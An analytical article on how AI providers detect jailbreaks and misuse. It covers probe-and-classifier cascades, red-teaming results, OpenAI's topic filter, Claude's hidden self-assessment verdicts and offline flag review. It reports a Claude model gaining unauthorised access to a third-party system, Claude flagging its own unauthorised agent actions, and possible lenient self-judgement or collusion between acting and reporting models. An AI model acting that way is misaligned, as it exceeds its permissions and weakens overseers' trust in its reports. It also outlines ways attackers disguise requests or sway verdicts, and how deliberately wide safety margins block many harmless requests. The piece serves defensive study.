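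The retrained detector also caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers, because its training data contained neither type of attack. A second method takes prompts that have already led to a harmful answer and tries their templates with other harmful requests. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts.

The second method was better at detecting new attacks because it relies on their effect on the model instead of familiar wording. On the main data set, however, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of effective jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. It also can't stop the first harmful answer, because it requires that answer as evidence. The researchers suggest using it to find new attacks, which analysts could then add to the faster detector's training data.

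## Systems that pair a fast screen with a slower classifier

To save compute, a cascade uses a fast screen to score every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. *TrajGuard* and *FreoStream* do this on a small scale, with a fast detector that flags an unfinished answer and a language model that confirms or overrules the flag. Anthropic and OpenAI have built larger systems of this kind for their public assistants.

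### What a false alarm costs at each stage

If the fast screen flags a harmless exchange, the slow classifier has to check it, but the user doesn't get a refusal. The operator can therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges, even if the screen also flags many harmless ones.

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the screen flags 99 of them along with 55,000 harmless exchanges. A system that blocked everything the screen flagged would refuse 5.5% of harmless exchanges. If the slow classifier instead checks the flagged exchanges and blocks only 95 harmful ones and 400 harmless ones, the recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 0.04%. The slow classifier never receives the harmful exchange that the screen missed, so the cascade's recall can't be higher than the screen's 99%.

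The average cost per exchange depends on e, the share of exchanges that the screen escalates:

cost = c_fast + e × c_slow

The table gives this cost as a percentage of running the slow classifier on everything.

| Share escalated | Screen costs a third as much as the slow classifier | Screen costs almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 1% |
| 5.5% | 39% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 43% | 10% |
| 30% | 63% | 30% |

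Using a screen that needs less compute saves far more than escalating fewer exchanges. With the more compute-intensive screen, cutting the escalation rate from 10% to 1% reduces total compute by only about a fifth, because the screen still runs on every exchange.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's 2025 system, Constitutional Classifiers, ran one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer as the model wrote it, but it was not a cascade. The company trained both classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but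 required 23.7% more computation.

When classifiers read the prompt and the answer separately, attackers could get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these attacks, whose disguises did not depend on the prompt, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers worried about this difference because it suggested that people could find attacks that reduce the model's ability even less.

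A single exchange classifier replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. It needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well when given the answer. However, that classifier was larger than the old answer classifier, so the new system used about 50% more compute than the old one.

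To measure robustness, the researchers paid red-teamers to attack each system. The red-teamers received eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one method that would work on all of them. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Language models graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

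Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in the system with separate classifiers and two in the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 were methods that worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

### From two text classifiers to a probe

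The next version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier needed about a third as much compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, and at that threshold it escalated about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the total compute, as the formula above predicts.

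This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer, better-optimised large classifier, which by itself reduced compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

The production system that Anthropic described in January 2026 screens exchanges with a linear probe on the protected model's hidden states. The probe needs almost no computation, so the slower classifier accounts for nearly all of what the system adds. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the slower classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

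The probe's score still counts after an exchange has been escalated. The final score combines the logits of the two detectors:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is −0.25, or a probability of 44%. If the classifier's logit is +1 instead, the final logit is 1.55, or 82%. A strongly negative classifier logit can therefore outweigh a positive probe logit, while a mildly positive one adds to the evidence against the exchange.

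In a shadow deployment, the system classified real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have been refused.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries | Failures and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 |
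| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and text classifier (production system) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the refusal rates are harder to compare. Anthropic reports that the production system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. A later implementation of the original design, shown in the top row of the table, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The production system's rate was about a third lower than that, and higher than the rates of the two systems developed just before it. The systems also protected different Claude models, whose users may have asked different kinds of questions.

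If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the production system's refusals could have been correct, compared with at most 2.6% of the original system's.

### How much the red-teaming can show

The failure rates of the three newer systems are based on two, five and one failures, so the systems can't be ranked with confidence. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 serious failures on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. The 95% confidence interval for the production system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

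There is somewhat better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three systems that do this had a combined total of eight serious failures in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. This is less than half the rate for separate classifiers, though chance could explain the difference.

The conditions also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for methods that worked on every question, and gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes probably made the later attacks more effective, which would favour the earlier systems in the comparison. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, since one person may try hundreds of small variations while another plans each attempt carefully.

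Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, but no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants in the reward programme found no such method against the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward programme therefore does not prove that none exists.

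The researchers also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system end to end. Such testing matters especially for a cascade, which has to pass exchanges and scores correctly between several components.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in two detectors' scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ. If the system averages the two scores, the standard deviation of the error becomes:

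s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two detectors' scores reduces the error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, by 13% if the correlation is 0.5, and by only about 3% if it is 0.9. Combining two detectors therefore helps little when both misclassify the same exchanges, however accurate each one is.

Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on their fixed set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and they also did better than the pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data they used for the test, which can exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as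 well.

The two kinds of detector probably differ because they use different evidence. A text classifier has to interpret the exchange from scratch. The protected model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe may detect traces of that interpretation in the model's hidden states. Both detectors were trained on similar examples, so the training data are unlikely to explain the difference.

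Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The evidence for this is mixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised attacks on Vicuna 7B to evade a probe, and the attacks succeeded every time. Such attacks should be more difficult against Claude, because its users can't read its hidden states. However, the low correlation between the two detectors comes from attacks not designed to fool both at once.

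On the same fixed attacks, a cascade that ran the text classifier only when the probe flagged a possible attack let fewer through than the text classifier alone, and used about a hundredth of the compute.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Even a good cascade makes mistakes in its final decision. Anthropic reduced the effect of those mistakes on users of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by sending requests that a classifier flags to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing them. The user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one, and the weaker model can give less help to someone who wants to do harm.

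The handover made it easier for Anthropic to block many requests that it did not consider dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see the purpose of the margin, suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. However, the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

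In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups and explained how the classifiers should treat each one.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until the company can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
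| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not gone beyond the safety margin.

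Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

How much these systems disrupt users depends heavily on what the users ask about. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions cites an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a handover on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic refused in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics. The average also doesn't show how specialists are affected. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but only 55.56% when blocked answers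 counted as failures. The classifiers must have blocked roughly two in five of these ordinary science questions.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards handed to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If every diverted task had ended in a refusal instead of a handover, the overall pass rate would have been about 19%.

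A handover can also mislead users if they don't know about it. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models. After AI researchers complained, its developer apologised and made them visible. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while Anthropic developed a more precise classifier. By early August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about symptoms,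 lab results and coursework, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5.

Retraining a classifier can help it separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which reduces false alarms at the same recall. Raising the threshold would also have reduced handovers, but only by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figures. It is therefore unclear how much of the 85% reduction came from better classification and how much from a narrower definition of what to block.

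### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI's system also has two tiers, but its fast screen looks for topics rather than harm. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the screen checks all conversations for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. It combines classifiers that read the model's hidden states with an updated version of an older topic classifier, and a flag from any of them escalates the conversation to a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner decides where the answer belongs in a list of threats, and the system blocks answers in high-risk categories.

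A topic is usually easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, and placing a question about viruses inside a story doesn't change its topic. But a topic filter also escalates ordinary questions from biology students, which takes more compute, and it may miss a request that hides its subject completely. Anthropic's probe can let ordinary biology questions pass without a second check, but it has to distinguish them from harmful ones, which is usually harder than recognising the topic.

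For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system can also pause an answer, as *TrajGuard* does. If the hidden states suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system sends no more text until a separate check is complete. A false alarm causes only a short delay, so it is acceptable for the early detector to raise many of them.

Pausing only the answers that the early detector flags can be much less disruptive than holding back every answer until it is complete. If the slower check took one second and interrupted 5.5% of answers, it would add an average of 0.055 seconds per answer. Holding back every 600-token answer would add 12 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The pause can't undo harm that occurs before the early detector reacts, so that detector still has to be fast and have high recall.

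OpenAI pauses the model for some kinds of checks but not all. A separate monitor runs while an AI agent works, looking for signs that the agent is acting outside its instructions. The system card warns that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has accepted more false alarms as its models have become more capable. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards for its Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's handover, except that the user chooses whether to switch.

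An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which OpenAI summarises in the GPT-6 Astra card, shows a similar trade-off in biology.

| Protected model | Requests refused that should be refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The test counts blocks by the classifiers, refusals by the model, and answers that avoid the question without openly refusing. It therefore measures the whole system and not the cascade alone, so the results don't show whether the topic filter, the safety reasoner or the model's own training caused the change.

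OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, and one part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which ordinary attackers lack. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Unlike Anthropic's study, the card gives no failure rate per query, so the robustness of the two companies' systems can't be compared.

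OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers, to make it less likely that one prompt gets past every layer. The same reasoning applies to combining a probe with a text classifier, since a second layer adds little if it fails on the same prompts as the first.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how one layer of that model's safeguards can make up for a fault in another. An early variant without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

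## Blocking an answer or flagging it silently afterwards

The cascades in the previous section stop an answer or hand the request to a weaker model, and the user can usually tell. A provider can instead deliver the answer, record a flag that the user never sees and have staff review the account later. This doesn't stop the first harmful answer, but the attacker doesn't find out which prompts the detector flagged, and the provider can combine evidence from many exchanges before acting.

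### What an attacker learns from a visible block

A refusal or an interrupted answer is useful feedback. An attacker can change one part of the prompt, try again and keep whatever gets further, and only one attempt has to work. If a detector blocks each attempt with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − rⁿ

Silent flags make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker, because each one can add a flag to the account. The next table compares an invented live detector that blocks 90% of attempts with an invented silent one that flags 80% and reports an account after three flags.

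| Attempts | At least one gets past the block | Account has three or more silent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 94% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent because people learn from each block, so the figures in the middle column may be too low for a skilled attacker. The right-hand column applies only to someone who keeps sending prompts, and an attacker whose first prompt works may have no reason to send a second.

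Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the model's live classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. A mistaken silent flag doesn't interrupt the user, so a provider can set a lower threshold for flagging than for blocking.

### Harm that a later flag can't undo

The main objection to silent flags is that the user already has the answer. Closing an account doesn't delete a weapon recipe from the user's computer, and for some requests a single answer is enough to do harm. An AI agent can also do lasting damage without giving the user any information, for example by deleting files or breaking into another company's network.

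Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an intrusion can go undiscovered for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system during a safety evaluation with a misconfigured internet connection. Anthropic discovered this in August and notified the affected party about seven months after the intrusion. The incident was not a jailbreak, but the delay would matter just as much after one.

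SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Attacker, No Provider*, argues that AI companies' safeguards are mostly reactive and that bans come after the damage. Its main example is a lone attacker who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 17 organisations over about three months in 2025. The attacker stole medical records and bank details, which a ban could not retrieve, and demanded ransoms, some of more than half a million dollars. The case is stronger evidence that bans come too late than that a live detector would have done better, since many steps of such an operation resemble ordinary security work.

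A ban may also fail to stop the attacker, who can open another account or use someone else's. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers. In those cases, the flags build up on the victim's account.

The harm from a delay depends largely on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose a fraud group plans 200 exchanges a day for 90 days, and the provider closes the group's account after three days. The group has received 600 of the 18,000 answers it wanted, or about 3%. With the same delay, someone who wanted a single dangerous procedure would already have it. Silent flags are therefore much better suited to long campaigns than to requests where one answer could do serious harm.

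### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has used silent flags on a large scale since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model that has just answered a user also judges the conversation.

After Claude finishes its answer, the system appends a short instruction, such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a short verdict. The verdict records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, followed by a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the verdict, and the system leaves both out of the conversation when the user sends another message.

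新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes two examples that Anthropic published. In one, a user who claimed to be running a security exercise got Claude to write what amounted to ransomware. The verdict included the violation, the fact that Claude had not refused, and a priority of 10, the highest. In the other, Claude refused, and the priority was 5. Recording refusals lets reviewers separate successful jailbreaks from failed attempts.

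The method adds little computation because, like the gist token in *Test-Time Immunization*, it reuses the KV cache. Another Chinese article, AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the average verdict at about ten tokens and the added computation at less than 2%. Ten tokens after a 600-token answer would add 1.7% to the generated text. The average can be this low because the model writes only that it found nothing to flag when a conversation is harmless.

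The instruction can include an exception for a particular customer. If a security team has permission to look for flaws in one open-source program, an administrator can name that program in the instruction. Claude then allows work on it but still flags attacks on anything else.

### Training the verdict without training the answer

Anthropic trained self-assessment in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, received the full safety policies in its prompt and wrote example verdicts for Claude to imitate. The training conversations included pairs of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. One paired a request to scan a hospital's internal network with a question from a student studying how vulnerabilities work. Some conversations were in other languages or used scrambled text.

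Many of these conversations showed Claude complying with a harmful request, because the model had to learn to report its own failures. Ordinary training on such conversations would also teach it to comply. The researchers therefore calculated the loss only on the tokens of the verdict. The user's messages and Claude's answers were part of the input, but the model was not trained to imitate them.

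The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes verdicts and receives a score for each. According to AI寒武纪, the score depended on six things:

- whether the verdict followed the required format
- whether it flagged the right conversations
- whether it chose the right category of harm
- whether it chose the right subcategory
- whether it correctly recorded a refusal
- how close its priority was to the teacher's

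Training on a teacher's verdicts avoids putting long policies in every prompt, but it also passes on the teacher's mistakes. If Mythos Preview misses a type of harm, its student will probably miss it too.

### How much self-assessment catches

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

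Larger models did much better. 新智元 gives the recall of four model sizes at the same false-positive rate:

| Model size | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Extra small | About 16% |
| Small | 44% |
| Medium | 53% |
| Large | 96% |

The largest model's 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, which suggests that the comparison of model sizes used easier conversations than the sample of Fable 5's real traffic. The trend still favours self-assessment over a small separate guard as models improve, because a provider that releases a stronger model also gets a stronger detector.

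Self-assessment also worked on types of harm missing from its training data. Removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud hardly lowered recall on those topics, and recall on fraud stayed above 80%. The model had presumably learned about fraud from its general training and needed the extra training mainly to learn how to report it.

Harmful exchanges are so rare that a false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic bans. APPSO's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026) explains that Anthropic combines verdicts instead of treating a single one as proof. A separate classifier with the full policy can examine suspicious cases, and people decide whether to close an account or notify the authorities. Other classifiers still block in real time.

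### The same verdicts as a live block

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live block. According to 新智元, the test used 24 tasks that broke the company's rules. Blocking lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, while silent self-assessment flagged 21 of the 24 runs. AI寒武纪 says the result was weak because attackers could see which message had set off the block and reword it until something worked.

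With 24 tasks, the two success rates correspond to 19 successful attacks without blocking and 13 with it, so blocking prevented about six. If the 21 flagged runs took place without blocking, at most three runs went unflagged, so self-assessment flagged at least 16 of the 19 successful attacks. Silent flags would not have stopped those attacks, but they would have given reviewers evidence of them.

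In a fraud campaign, flagging 16 successful jailbreaks is probably more useful than blocking six, because reviewers can close the accounts before most of the harm occurs. Blocking the six matters more when the jailbreaks seek weapons instructions.

The test is small enough that, if blocking had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 19 and 13 would still appear about one time in eight, treating the two sets of runs as independent. The result also applies to only one detector, which classifies an answer only after it is complete, so it doesn't show that live blocking is generally weak. Red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's probe-based cascade also received feedback from its blocks, and they found only one serious failure.

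### Whether a model excuses itself

Self-assessment relies on the judgement of a model that a jailbreak may have just manipulated into helping. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate moderation model understands less but is isolated from the jailbreak that affected the main model. Self-assessment works only if the instruction to reflect breaks the attacker's framing. If a fictional scene leads Claude to treat ransomware as part of a harmless exercise, Claude may still treat it that way when it writes the verdict.

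The reported tests suggest that this usually doesn't happen. Most of the 24 attacks succeeded, but self-assessment flagged nearly all the runs. We might also expect a model to report what it failed to refuse, because Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked directly. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing without changing its judgement of the request. Training on conversations in which Claude had complied should strengthen this separation between refusal and judgement.

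But an attacker who knows about the hidden instruction can try to influence the verdict too. They could claim in the prompt that the conversation has official approval, or tell the model how to answer any later question about safety. Measuring this risk would require red-teamers who know how self-assessment works and are rewarded for avoiding flags. Silent flagging gives the provider some protection because the attacker can't see whether the trick worked. An attacker with many accounts could still compare which ones survive, but this is much slower than testing prompts against a visible block.

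The objection is stronger when the model itself is the problem. According to 新智元, Claude several times reported itself in self-assessments for taking unauthorised actions as an agent. The model can therefore report its own misconduct, but there is no way to tell from these reports how often it failed to. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that a model may judge its own actions leniently, or that the acting and reporting models may in effect collude. A model that deliberately hid an action in its answer could also hide it in the verdict.

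O’Shei expects organisations to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't talk its way past.

### Adding up flags by account

Every night, Anthropic's system totals the flags for each organisation and reports any organisation with several high-priority flags to the safety team. This helps detect misuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Zhang and colleagues mention a campaign in late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. A single request to scan a server could come from a legitimate tester, but scans of one organisation after another, followed by attempts to collect passwords, are much harder to explain as legitimate testing.

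Counting flags would be misleading because busy accounts get more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a person with 100 harmless exchanges a day averages one false flag a day and has about an 8% chance of getting three or more. A company with 10,000 harmless exchanges a day gets about 100 false flags. If one employee adds 20 harmful exchanges and the detector catches 78% of them, the total rises to about 116. The daily total typically varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so the increase would be hard to notice.

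Priority scores make the count more useful. If only one harmless exchange in 100,000 received a high-priority flag by mistake, the same company would get one such false flag every ten days, and several in a day would be a clear warning. But false flags can still cluster. A toxicology laboratory may ask similar questions every day, and a detector that misclassifies one of them will probably misclassify the rest. Ten flags of this kind are little more evidence than one, so someone has to read the conversations.

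Waiting until night also gives an attacker time. An agent that starts at nine in the morning and writes 50 tokens per second generates 2.7 million tokens by midnight.

Silent review is also harder for innocent users to challenge. APPSO notes that users can't see the flags or the reasons for them, and don't know which ordinary discussions the model might misinterpret. A person who gets a mistaken refusal knows about it and can rephrase the request or complain.

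### What offline review has found

According to 新智元, more than half of the organisations that self-assessment identified had triggered no other alert in the previous month. About a third of the self-assessment flags concerned behavior that Anthropic's existing categories didn't cover. This is good evidence that self-assessment finds cases the other detectors miss, though it doesn't show how many cases self-assessment and the other detectors all miss.

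In one case, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That total may include requests that Claude refused. In September, self-assessment exposed a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust. Totals by account should reveal repeated misuse of both kinds.

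Self-assessment is only one source of evidence for such investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The report covers the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so it can't show what share of misuse the company finds.

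Stored conversations also let a provider check for misuse after a live detector fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the record of flagged chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

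After the January intrusion, Anthropic ran a much larger search. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Offline review can also use a cascade, even one far too slow to run during an answer.

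### The price in stored conversations

A live detector can block an answer and then discard the text, but offline review requires storing conversations, which may contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, and that the official reason is to detect misuse spread over several requests.

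Thirty days of transcripts is enough for nightly totals but not for some investigations. A provider that deleted transcripts after 30 days could not have found a January intrusion in August. It would also lose its record of the first two months of a three-month operation, unless it kept the flags longer than the text.

Many businesses have instead negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. As of October 2026, Anthropic did not run self-assessment on this traffic. That protects confidential data, but an attacker who stole one of these accounts could avoid self-assessment.

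Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to close this gap. The company announced it in September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

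This arrangement should work best against a thief with stolen credentials or a single dishonest employee, because the customer wants to find them and knows what its staff normally do. It offers less protection if the customer itself is behind the misuse, since the people who investigate the alert may be involved. The customer also has to review false alarms, and a small company may have nobody available to check an alert before the attacker has finished.
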